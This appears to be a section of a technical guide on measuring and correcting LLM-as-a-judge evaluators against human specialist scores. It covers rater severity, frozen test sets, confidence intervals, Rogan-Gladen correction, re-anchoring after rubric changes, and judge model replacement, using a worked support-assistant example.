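Adjudication settles individual disputes but can hide a pattern in them. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two common patterns: severity, where a grader gives lower scores than colleagues do for work of the same quality, and central tendency, where a grader avoids both ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 4, central tendency bunches the human scores around 2 and 3, so an evaluator that correctly uses the whole scale will seem to disagree with the human graders. The support assistant is graded pass/fail, which has no middle, so only severity matters there.

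Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish separate graders' habits from the quality of the work with the many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in exam scoring. For output *n*, criterion *i*, grader *j* and score level *k*, the model is

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

Here P_k is the probability that the grader gives score *k*, and P_{k−1} is the probability of the next lower score. θ is the quality of the output, δ the difficulty of the criterion, ρ the severity of the grader, and τ the point on the scale where that grader moves from one level to the next. With a single pass/fail criterion and δ and τ set to zero, the log-odds of a pass are quality minus severity. Suppose a grader of average severity (ρ = 0) has a 70% chance of passing a certain reply, which is a log-odds of 0.85. For a grader with a severity of 0.8, the log-odds fall to 0.05, which is a 51% chance of passing the same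 reply.

They applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to summaries of news articles, on seven-point scales for four aspects of quality. Most of the summaries came from language models. Raters who scored the same summary agreed poorly, with quadratic weighted kappas from 0.31 to 0.50. In the raw averages, T5 ranked first among the language models. After the adjustment, two language models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Severe raters had scored one of those two models, and one of those raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

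The new ranking is uncertain because it assumes that raters were, on average, equally strict with every source of summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a single model for all the sources from the data, so they fitted the model separately for each one and needed this assumption to compare the results. They describe the work as a proof of concept, but it does show that a ranking can depend on who did the grading.

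The adjustment is possible only if graders score some of the same cases, as in Zhang and Esposito's interview study. With three specialists, the team can give each pair a third of the replies, so any two specialists share about 67. The team hardly needs a Rasch model at that size. If one specialist passes 62% of the shared replies and the other passes 74%, a supervisor should go through the differences with both of them before the team freezes the scores. One person's standard can also shift over the months, which a later section covers.

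### Cases for tuning and cases for checking

A team needs human-scored cases both to tune its evaluator, for example by comparing prompt wordings or fitting a calibration map, and to measure how good the evaluator is. It should use separate cases for each purpose. During tuning, the team keeps whatever happens to work on the tuning cases, so agreement on those cases overstates how good the evaluator is. Before any tuning starts, the team should divide the scored replies at random into a tuning set and the frozen set, keeping all replies from one conversation in the same set. The RULERS system used 200 human-scored cases for its calibration map alone, so a team that wants a map and a check of similar size needs about 400.

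Repeated checking also makes the frozen set less reliable. Suppose the team writes ten prompts, each with a true disagreement rate of 14%, runs them all on the 200 frozen replies and keeps the one with the lowest measured rate. Chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the lowest of ten independent results is about 1.5 standard deviations below the average. The chosen prompt would therefore show roughly 10% disagreement and look like an improvement, although it is no better than the other nine. In practice, prompts for the same judge model tend to fail on the same replies, so the apparent improvement would be smaller.

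Choosing an evaluator version by its result on the frozen set makes the set a less reliable test. Regrading the set every week with an unchanged evaluator does not, because the team isn't using the results to choose a version. The team can limit the problem by comparing candidates on the tuning set, running only the winner on the frozen set and logging every such run. It can also keep back another hundred scored replies for the most important decisions. If people read individual failures in the frozen set and rewrite the prompt to fix them, those replies have become tuning cases and the team has to replace them.

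### How many cases

The evaluator's 28 disagreements in 200 cases give a rate of 14%, with a sampling error of about five points either way. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives the range for the true rate more exactly. For a measured rate *p* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

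The interval here is (0.1496 ± 0.0490) / 1.0192, so the evaluator may disagree with the specialists on about 10% to 19.5% of replies. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar answer for these numbers but breaks down in small groups. If there are no disagreements, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator were certain to be perfect.

| Cases | Disagreements | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
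|---|---|---|---|
| 800 replies | 112 | 14% | 11.8% to 16.6% |
| 200 replies | 28 | 14% | 9.9% to 19.5% |
| 30 refund disputes | 6 | 20% | 9.5% to 37.3% |
| 20 warranty questions | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16.1% |

The team needs four times as many cases to halve the width of the interval. The two small strata have too few cases to give precise error rates. The evaluator's error rate on refund disputes might be twice its rate on other replies or no higher, and 20 warranty questions without an error are compatible with a true error rate of one in seven. If a decision depends on refund disputes, that stratum needs 100 or 200 cases. Otherwise the team should publish only the overall rate and treat the strata as hints about where to look.

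Extra borderline cases make the overall disagreement rate wrong unless the team gives them less weight. Suppose borderline replies make up 10% of normal use and the original random sample of 200 contains 20 of them. The team adds 50 more, and the evaluator disagrees with the specialists on 40% of the borderline replies in both the original sample and the added set.

| | Share of normal use | Replies scored | Disagreements | Rate |
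|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear replies | 90% | 180 | 20 | 11.1% |
| Borderline replies | 10% | 70 | 28 | 40% |
| Simple total | | 250 | 48 | 19.2% |
| Weighted by share of use | | | | 14% |

The correct figure for normal use is 0.9 × 11.1% + 0.1 × 40% = 14%. Dividing 48 by 250 gives 19.2%, which could lead someone to conclude that the evaluator has become worse when only the frozen set has changed. The 50 additional replies barely narrow the interval for the overall rate, but they narrow the interval for borderline replies from 22–61% to 29–52%.

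Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, point out that when current scorers re-score old exam answers, analysts commonly use statistical procedures that incorrectly assume a multinomial sample, in effect one simple random draw.

### Correcting the pass rate for known errors

The frozen set also lets the team estimate how the specialists would have judged replies they never saw. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the evaluator passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. In the 200-case table in the first section, sensitivity is 130/140 (92.9%) and specificity is 42/60 (70%).

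If θ is the true pass rate, the evaluator's passes consist of good replies that it recognises and bad replies that it misses:

observed pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

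*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. For an observed pass rate of 80%, the corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.929 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.629, or about 79.5%.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error almost cancel out when about 81% of replies are good. At other pass rates it is much larger.

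| Observed pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | 47.7% |
| 68% | 60.5% |
| 74% | 70.0% |
| 80% | 79.5% |
| 90% | 95.5% |

An imperfect evaluator makes real changes in the pass rate look smaller. The measured pass rate fell six points, from 74% in March to 68% in April. If the assistant caused all of that fall, the true pass rate fell nine and a half points.

Subtracting the evaluator's measured leniency of four points is simpler than using the Rogan-Gladen formula but less reliable. In the earlier example where the assistant improves until specialists pass 90% of its replies, the unchanged evaluator passes 86.5%. Subtracting four points gives 82.5%, which is further from the truth than the raw figure. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives 90%. Lee and colleagues found the same in a simulation that held the true pass rate of the new cases at 50% and varied the pass rate of the human-scored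 cases from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but the estimate that subtracts the average error did not.

The corrected pass rate is much less precise than the raw one. With 1,000 replies in the week, the raw 80% has a sampling error of 2.5 points either way, but Lee and colleagues' interval for the corrected rate runs from 72% to 88%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 200 human-scored cases, so grading unlimited new replies would narrow the interval by only about a point on each side. Lee and colleagues tested the interval on a simulated judge very similar to this evaluator, with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 new cases and 200 human-scored ones. Over 10,000 runs, their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at the few pass rates where the judge's errors cancel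 out.

A team could instead have the specialists grade 200 of this week's replies and ignore the evaluator, which would give a narrower interval of about 74% to 85%. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and found none accurate enough to beat the same number of human grades. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The correction saves work on a weekly score because the specialists grade 200 replies once and the team can reuse the result every week. An error in the measured sensitivity or specificity also tends to push every week's figure the same way, so the trend is more trustworthy than the level.

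Reusing the result is legitimate only if the evaluator recognises good and bad replies in the new weeks as often as it did in the frozen set. The share of good replies can change. Suppose a new version of the assistant writes bad replies that sound more convincing, and the evaluator's specificity falls from 70% to 50%. The same observed 80% then corresponds to a true pass rate of 70%, but the team would still report 79.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this requirement judge invariance when a team applies one set of error rates to several models.

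Testing the requirement takes a fresh sample of human-scored replies, because on the frozen set the formula converts the evaluator's 74% to exactly 70%, the specialists' figure, by construction. A new evaluator version needs its own error rates in any case.

The way cases are sampled can also distort the error rates. Suppose the team had drawn 100 replies that the evaluator passed and 100 that it failed. At the rates in the original table, specialists would pass 88 of the replies it passed and 19 of those it failed. Without weights, the estimated sensitivity would be 88/107, or 82%, and the estimated specificity 81/93, or 87%, although the evaluator is the same. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of cases between replies that humans judged good and bad to make the interval as short as possible. For this evaluator, it gives roughly 133 good and 67 bad, close to the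 140 and 60 in the random sample.

The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak, because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports that the estimate becomes unstable when J is small. At a J of 0.63, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.6 points in the corrected rate, and at a J of 0.1 it becomes ten.

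*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the method in favourable conditions. GPT-5.4 judged whether two items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94, for a J of 0.84. The study used those rates to correct results over 65,704 pairs, and it lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. It resampled whole papers to calculate its intervals, because pairs from one paper are not independent. A support team with several replies from each conversation should resample whole conversations for the same reason.

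Conditions were much worse in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. The judge caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and nobody had measured its specificity. The study estimates that true fault rates could be three to six times the reported ones, but it calls this an illustration because the judge's sensitivity was measured on failure patterns and the fault rate on single conversation turns. It also warns that when such a judge reports almost no faults, the reported rate gives no information about the true one.

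### Re-scoring old answers in school tests

Specialists who scored the frozen set in January may apply the same rubric more strictly by autumn. School testing programmes face the same problem when they compare this year's pupils with those of several years ago. They have current scorers re-score answers from the earlier test, then compare the new scores with the original ones.

For TIMSS 2023, each country that had run the digital test in both 2019 and 2023 re-scored answers from 2019. Bookbinder and colleagues describe the procedure. The scoring guide for a repeated question has to stay the same. The software divides 200 old answers per question among the scorers, and everyone who scores those parts of the test must take part. The re-scoring happens during the main scoring, so the old answers are re-scored by the same people, and in the same period, as the new ones.

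*Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data* (Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues, 2025) reports that, averaged across countries, the 2023 scorers gave exactly the same score as their predecessors in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on subject and grade. This check covered three mathematics and seven science questions in fourth grade, and three mathematics and six science questions in eighth grade. Two scorers working in the same country in 2023 agreed in 94% to 97% of cases. The lower agreement with the earlier scorers may partly reflect a change in standards, but the second comparison also covered many more questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

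According to the documentation for the US government's National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), agreement with the earlier scores should be within 8 percentage points of the agreement that scorers reached with one another in the earlier year. For questions with four to six points, the limit is 10 percentage points. Comparing against the scorers' own agreement accounts for how consistently people can score each kind of question, since 60% agreement can be acceptable on a complex writing task but would be alarming on a simple mathematics question.

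To see whether current scorers had become stricter or more lenient, NAEP also used a t statistic, the average difference between new and old scores divided by its standard error. NAEP's *t statistics*, a page last updated in 2009, gives an acceptable range of −1.5 to 1.5. If t fell outside that range, scorers had to stop until their supervisors found a remedy, usually a discussion of sample answers or retraining. The range was narrow enough to cause false alarms in about 15% of comparisons where nothing was wrong. The support evaluator's 18 wrong passes and 10 wrong fails give an average difference of 0.04, a standard error of 0.0264 and a t of 1.52. That is slightly outside the range, so a human scorer with the same record would have had to stop.

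*Equating a Mixed-Format Test* (Liao and colleagues, 2019) studied ways of putting scores from two versions of a test on one scale. Using old written answers as the link without re-scoring them produced large errors. Using only multiple-choice questions did better but still left an error of more than half a point. Re-scoring by one person gave results similar to re-scoring by two, which suggests that a company can do the re-scoring with one specialist per reply.

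The support team could mix 100 frozen replies into the specialists' ordinary review work every quarter, without marking them as old. If the specialists originally agreed with one another on 90.5% of replies, the lowest acceptable agreement under NAEP's limit would be 82.5%. When agreement falls below the limit, a testing programme retrains its scorers because it has promised to keep the standard fixed. But a company first has to find out whether the specialists have drifted from a standard it still wants or it now wants a different one, in which case the rubric needs a new version.

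## Changing the rubric and re-anchoring the evaluator

Companies change their rubrics when a policy changes, a regulator imposes a new duty, or customers complain about replies that passed. They also change them because people often discover what they want from a reply only while grading.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners with experience of building products on language models build an evaluator for GPT-3.5's outputs. GPT-3.5 had extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence describing each person or thing. A tool called EvalGen suggested pass/fail criteria, which the participants edited. They then graded outputs as good or bad, and for each criterion the tool chose the piece of code or judge prompt whose results best matched their grades.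 Participants had up to 40 minutes with the tool and thought aloud as they used it.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns. One of them admitted to failing outputs only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for this process, in which people work out the criteria they need for grading by grading outputs.

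The researchers doubt that longer sessions would have settled the criteria, because participants kept adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare graders to courts, which never fully settle a standard because new cases keep arriving. Forty minutes on one task is too short to tell whether a company's criteria would still be changing after several hundred replies. Still, the study suggests that a rubric written before anyone has graded will soon need changes, so a team should grade a few dozen replies before freezing the rubric.

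Experts' standards are also often unwritten. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer a rubric from reviewers' comments on drafts, then revise the rubric wherever it led to the wrong comment. A judge model scored from 0 to 10 how well the predicted comments matched the real ones. Averaged over nine tasks, the score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the initial rubric and 4.93 with the revised one. Most of that gain came from tasks whose comments the researchers had generated from a known rubric. On real reviews of research proposals, the score rose only from 3.00 to 3.42, so reviewers' comments are useful for finding missing criteria but not enough to recover the whole standard.

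The changes that Shankar and colleagues saw may not all have been improvements. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for answers to three requests in the relevant field. Participants first wrote criteria from the request alone, then revised or added to them after reading three answers from language models. One dietitian ruled out two diets after an answer had recommended them, probably applying a standard they already held but hadn't written down. It is less clear whether the criteria about layout and clarity also reflected existing standards. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before seeing any answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards.

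Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular answers. They compare such a reaction to overfitting, where a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Their study can't separate the two because everyone in a field saw the same three answers to each request. A second group that saw different answers would have helped.

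Designers of evaluation tools disagree about when to write criteria. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write them before seeing any output, though they haven't tested whether such criteria give more reliable scores. The scoring tool Attune, described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), instead derives criteria from the outputs that people are scoring. A company can combine the approaches by letting specialists propose a criterion after reading replies, then testing it on 50 replies from other weeks that the specialists haven't seen. If the criterion changes hardly any of those grades, it was probably a reaction to one odd batch.

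### Why old human scores can't judge a new rubric

Suppose the support managers add a fourth criterion requiring replies to say how long the next step will take. A specialist who passed a reply in January recorded only that it met the three criteria in force at the time. That score is still correct under the old standard, but it doesn't show whether the reply meets the new criterion.

Checking the new evaluator against the old scores therefore marks it wrong whenever it correctly fails a reply for leaving out the time. If the team then tunes the prompt to remove those "errors", the tuning undoes the rubric change. The scores in the tuning set are out of date for the same reason.

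Re-anchoring means having people score the frozen set under the new rubric and measuring the new evaluator against those scores.

### The re-anchoring procedure

The team first decides whether the change affects meaning or only wording, which it already has to do to assign the three-part version number. If the change affects meaning, the team should also predict which grades can change and in which direction. For example, a reply must meet every criterion in the support rubric to pass, so adding a criterion can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass.

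The specialists then try the new rubric on the tuning set. Because of criteria drift, they will probably want to reword the new criterion after applying it to real replies. For instance, they may have to decide whether "shortly" counts as saying how long something takes. They should settle such questions before anyone opens the frozen set, because a change halfway through would leave half the set scored under different wording.

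Once the text is final, the specialists score the frozen set blind again. They also shouldn't see the old scores or a list of the replies the managers expect to fail. They record a separate verdict for each criterion.

Human raters' verdicts may change for reasons unrelated to the new rubric. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each person unknowingly rated one idea in both rounds. The intraclass correlation between the two ratings, which would be 1 if everyone repeated their rating exactly, was 0.59.

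Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new AI-generated ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the repeated idea had gone up by 0.44. After they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the improvement disappeared, leaving a difference of −0.16 (95% interval −0.77 to 0.45). Without the repeated idea, they would have had no reason to doubt the improvement. The fitting may still have helped, because the interval is wide and the rise in the repeated idea's rating could be due to chance.

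The support team can use its three unchanged criteria in the same way. If the specialists also change many verdicts on those criteria, either their own standard has changed or the new criterion has affected how they read the others. They can find out which by scoring about 40 of the replies under the old rubric before they see the new one.

Next, the team runs the old and new evaluators on the frozen set on the same day. The old evaluator's stored grades aren't enough, because the provider may have changed the judge model since. The team should then compare the new evaluator's grades with the new human scores, both overall and for each criterion. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), a study of essay scoring and instruction following, reports that more complex criteria and conservative ways of combining verdicts tended to lower agreement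 with people, while representative examples with context raised it. A team that adds a criterion to a rubric where every criterion must pass should therefore expect agreement to fall somewhat, and should give the judge model worked examples of the new criterion.

A rubric change may also have little effect on the judge model's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 medical conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the answer unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of the pairs involving Google's Gemma model and 32.2% of those involving Meta's Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, so the true failure rate could be lower. The team can check for this problem by taking replies whose human score has changed and counting how often the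 new evaluator matches the new score.

If the team has two candidate prompts for the new rubric, it should compare them on the tuning set. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares rubric versions with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the cases where the verdict changed. To use the test to compare the prompts' accuracy, the team would count the cases that only one prompt got right. Suppose only prompt A is right on nine cases and only prompt B is right on three. If the prompts were equally good, each of these cases would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the team would need more cases before preferring A.

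The team also shouldn't choose which clauses to reword by how much judge models disagree about them. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, rewriting randomly chosen clauses gave slightly higher agreement with people on all three datasets than rewriting the most disputed ones, although the differences could be due to chance.

The team then approves or rejects the new version, using limits it set before seeing the results. The managers decide whether the rubric describes what they want, and the engineers decide whether the evaluator applies it well enough. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a similar step for automatically written rubrics, in which a reviewing model sees the same answer graded under the old and new criteria. The reviewer is told that a changed verdict alone doesn't prove that the repair works. It must find a failing verdict that catches the known defect, and it must reject restrictions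 that exclude valid answers. In the support team's case, somebody should read the replies that used to pass and now fail. If many of them would have served the customer well, the rubric needs more work. If the specialists disagree about the new criterion, the wording is probably unclear, and changing the judge prompt won't fix it.

### A worked example with 200 replies

When the specialists score the frozen set again, the number of replies they pass falls from 140 to 112. Twenty-nine grades change from pass to fail, and one changes from fail to pass. The new criterion can't explain the change to a pass, so either the old grade or the new one is a mistake, and a supervisor should look at that reply.

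The evaluator passed 148 replies under the old rubric and 122 under the new one. The table compares the old evaluator with the old human scores, then the new evaluator with both sets of human scores.

| | Old evaluator, old scores | New evaluator, old scores | New evaluator, new scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists pass | 140 (70%) | 140 (70%) | 112 (56%) |
| Evaluator passes | 148 (74%) | 122 (61%) | 122 (61%) |
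| Both pass | 130 | 112 | 107 |
| Only the evaluator passes | 18 | 10 | 15 |
| Only the specialists pass | 10 | 28 | 5 |
| Both fail | 42 | 50 | 73 |
| Disagreement rate | 14% | 19% | 10% |
| Signed bias | +4 points | −9 points | +5 points |

A team that kept the old human grades would see disagreement rise from 14% to 19% and would probably reject the new evaluator. But on 24 of those 38 disagreements, the evaluator gave the grade that the specialists now give. The other 14 are errors on replies whose human grade didn't change. The team would also miss six errors on replies where the evaluator still gives the old grade but the specialists no longer do. Measured against the new grades, the evaluator made 20 errors, a rate of 10%.

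The evaluator therefore matched the specialists on 24 of the 30 replies whose grade changed (a 20% error rate) and on 156 of the other 170 (8%). The 20% is uncertain because it is based on only 30 replies, but it suggests that the prompt most needs better examples for the new criterion.

The evaluator's pass rate on the same 200 replies fell 13 points, from 74% to 61%. The change in an evaluator's pass rate equals the change in the human pass rate plus the change in bias. Here the human pass rate fell 14 points and the bias rose one point, so the stricter standard accounts for the whole fall. The change in bias is much smaller than its sampling error.

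Old human scores can also distort later corrections. The new evaluator seems nine points too harsh when compared with them, but adding nine points to its 61% pass rate would give 70%, which is the specialists' pass rate under the old standard. The Rogan-Gladen formula also gives a wrong estimate if the team keeps using the old error rates. It converts an observed 61% to 49% with the old sensitivity of 92.9% and specificity of 70%, but to the correct 56% with the new sensitivity of 107/112 (95.5%) and specificity of 73/88 (83%).

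Leaving the old evaluator in place would be even worse. It passes 74% of replies, while the specialists now pass 56%, so its bias would be +18 points.

The team can publish the change in a short notice next to the chart:

> From 6 July 2026, a reply must also include how long the next step will take. On the same 200 replies, the evaluator passes 74% under the old rubric and 61% under the new one, while specialists pass 70% and 56%. Figures from before and after this date should not be compared.

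The chart should show a gap between the old and new figures, because a line joining them would look like a collapse in quality.

### Scoring fewer cases again

Each specialist who grades 200 replies on four criteria must give 800 verdicts. The team often needs fewer, because many rubric changes affect only some of the cases.

| Change to an all-must-pass rubric | Grades that can change | Least work for the specialists |
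|---|---|---|
| Add a criterion | Pass to fail | Grade the new criterion on replies that passed |
| Remove a criterion | Fail to pass | None, if they recorded each criterion separately |
| Redefine a criterion | Either direction | Grade that criterion on every reply it could apply to |
| Require only some of the criteria | Fail to pass | None, if they recorded each criterion separately |

In the worked example, each specialist would grade 140 replies on one criterion, which takes 140 verdicts instead of 800. The specialists should also score a random sample of the remaining replies in full to check the assumption that nothing else has changed.

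A small check can miss changed grades. Suppose the specialists check 20 of the 60 replies that failed before, and six of the 60 would now get a different grade. The sample would miss all six about 8% of the time. If the check finds a changed grade that isn't an obvious slip, the specialists should score the whole set.

The shortcut fails when the team can't tell which cases a change affects. If the managers redefine "answers the customer's question", almost any reply could be affected. A rule about refunds looks narrower, but a search for the word "refund" would miss a customer who asked for "my money back".

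It also fails when the specialists' standard has moved since January. The frozen set would then combine January's verdicts on three criteria with July's on the fourth, so the result would not reflect a single standard. People may also judge a criterion differently on its own than alongside others. Sunkavalli found a similar effect in judge models. When a model scored several aspects of an essay in one call, a common impression influenced all the scores, and scoring each aspect in a separate call halved the effect. The new evaluator should therefore always regrade the whole frozen set, even when the specialists score only part of it.

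### Continuing the time series

The managers will still want to know whether the assistant has improved since March. The team can rescore the old replies with the new evaluator, run both evaluators for a while, or start a new series of scores.

| Option | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore old replies | One extra grading run; needs stored replies and context | The evaluator may make different errors on old replies |
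| Run both versions for an overlap period | Double grading for some weeks; needs the old judge model | The measured gap may not hold in other periods |
| Start a new series | No extra grading | Nobody can see the trend across the break |

Rescoring is usually the best choice if the team has kept the replies, the customers' messages and the policies in force at the time. The 18 weeks from 2 March to 6 July contain 18,000 graded replies. The experiment in *Agreement Without Alignment* took 129,770 judge requests and cost $236.69 at bulk prices, or about 0.18 cents per request. At that price, rescoring all 18,000 replies would cost about $33. Support conversations with policy texts attached may be much longer than the items in that experiment, but even at ten times the price, rescoring would cost only about $330.

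The new evaluator's error rates come from the frozen set, so they may not apply to replies from an older version of the assistant. Specialists can test this by scoring 50 replies from the earliest month under the new rubric. Rescored figures show how old replies measure up to today's standard, but they can also be unfair to the people who built the assistant, since in March nobody had asked for replies to state the time. The team should keep the original figures as a record of how well the assistant met the standard that applied then.

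An overlap period works for a team that hasn't stored old replies but can still run the old evaluator. Both versions grade the same new replies, so the difference between their pass rates can't come from the assistant or the mix of questions. If the two versions disagree on about 15% of replies, the sampling error on the 13-point gap is five points either way with the 200 frozen replies and about one point with four weeks of new ones.

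Subtracting those 13 points from every earlier week assumes that the same share of replies left out the time in every week, which the overlap can't show. The gap will also shrink once the assistant states the time in nearly every reply, because the new evaluator's pass rate will rise while the old one's stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* describes a similar limit when the judge model changes, because no single conversion formula can restore the order of items that have changed places in the ranking.

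If the new evaluator records a verdict for each criterion, the team may be able to continue the old series without running the old evaluator. The team would count a reply as passing under the old rubric if the reply meets the original three criteria, whatever the verdict on the fourth. This works only if adding the fourth criterion hasn't changed how the judge model grades the other three. The team can check this on the frozen set, where the three-criteria pass rate should still be close to 74% and the individual grades should mostly match the old evaluator's.

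Starting a new series is right when the old replies are gone or when the new rubric measures something so different that a joint trend would mean little. It takes no extra work, but no trend will be visible for several weeks. A team could also change the rubric to hide an embarrassing decline. Publishing both evaluators' results on the frozen set makes that harder, because readers can see how much of the difference came from the new standard.

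### FrontierMath: correcting the standard behind published scores

The research organisation Epoch AI had to make this kind of break in 2026 with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. FrontierMath has no rubric, because models are graded only on whether their final answer is correct. But errors in the problems can make published scores wrong, just as a faulty rubric can. On 11 May, Epoch AI posted a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised new scores after people had checked the flags.

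Version 2 followed on 12 June. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in the three easier tiers, and corrected 12 and removed seven in the hardest. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) and left 338.

Epoch began a new series of scores and filled in part of its history. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that Epoch added version 2 scores for a selection of notable models, and that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Scores should rise when wrong answers are corrected, because a model that had solved such a problem correctly had received no credit. The claim about rankings is second-hand and covers only the models that Epoch chose.

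The old results remain available under their own label. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records smaller changes. Epoch raised the version number when it upgraded its testing software and when it began to allow 2% of the problems in a run to fail for technical reasons. After one set of corrections, it adjusted the affected models' scores. Several models had correctly answered the flawed wording of a public problem, but Epoch left those scores alone because the public problems are only illustrations.

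Any difference between a model's version 1 and version 2 scores reflects both the corrections to some problems and the removal of 12 others, plus random variation if Epoch reran the model. Epoch could separate these effects by comparing the two runs on the 203 problems it neither corrected nor removed. The standard stayed the same on those problems, so any difference there must come from the model or how Epoch ran it.

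## Replacing the judge model while the rubric stays the same

Teams replace their judge model when the provider retires it, or when a newer model seems likely to grade better or cost less. Because the rubric stays the same, the specialists' scores on the frozen set remain valid, so a team can test the new model against them before using it to grade new replies.

Replacing the judge model often changes the average score by a large amount. Sunkavalli had five pairs of older and newer judge models score the same 977 Brazilian school essays on a 1,000-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The previous Sonnet update, from 4 to 4.5, had raised scores by 45 points, so a provider's last update doesn't show whether the next one will raise or lower scores. All the models ran on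 one hosting platform, and changes in its software may account for part of these shifts.

### Origin, order and resolution

Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang show in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* that the average is only one of three things that can change. They write a judge's score for a case *x* as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here *z(x)* lists the judge's estimates of how well the case meets each criterion, *w* is the weight it gives each criterion, and *b* is an offset that makes it generally harsher or more lenient. The function *g* converts the result to a score on the scale. Small differences between cases show up in the scores if *g* is steep but disappear if it is nearly flat.

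Suppose judges rate support replies out of ten for accuracy and clarity, and the old judge weights accuracy at 60% and clarity at 40%. The last three columns show what happens to three replies if the offset drops by one point, if the two weights swap, or if *g* becomes flat.

| Reply | Accuracy | Clarity | Old score | Lower offset | New weights | Flat *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7 |
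| B | 5 | 10 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 7 |

With the lower offset, only the origin of the scale has moved, and subtracting one point from the old scores puts them on the new scale. The same kind of repair works whenever the weights stay the same. Because *g* always increases, one can undo it to recover the weighted sum from the old score, then apply the new judge's offset and conversion:

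new score = g_new(g_old⁻¹(old score) − b_old + b_new)

This formula requires only the old score and never changes the order of two cases. A calibration map estimates the formula.

The new weights change the scores of replies A and B from 7.0 each to 6.0 and 8.0. A formula that uses only the old score must give both replies the same result, so it can't be right for both. Replies A and C also swap places in the ranking. Zhang and Yang prove that some pairs always swap when the new weights are not a multiple of the old ones, provided the cases are varied enough. Calibration also fails with a flat *g*, because all three replies score 7 and no map can recover the differences between them.

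The model can classify a change but can't show which criterion gained weight, because z(x) and the weights can't be observed directly. It also assumes that both judges identify the same strengths and weaknesses in a case. This is doubtful because, in the study below, when scores moved by at least a point, the new Gemma and Mistral judges had usually cited different defects from their predecessors.

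A pass/fail evaluator gives less information than one that scores replies, but the direction in which its verdicts change is still useful. If the new judge is stricter but ranks replies in the same order, it fails some replies that the old one passed and passes none that the old one failed. If verdicts change in both directions more often than they do between two runs of the same judge, this suggests that the new judge ranks replies differently.

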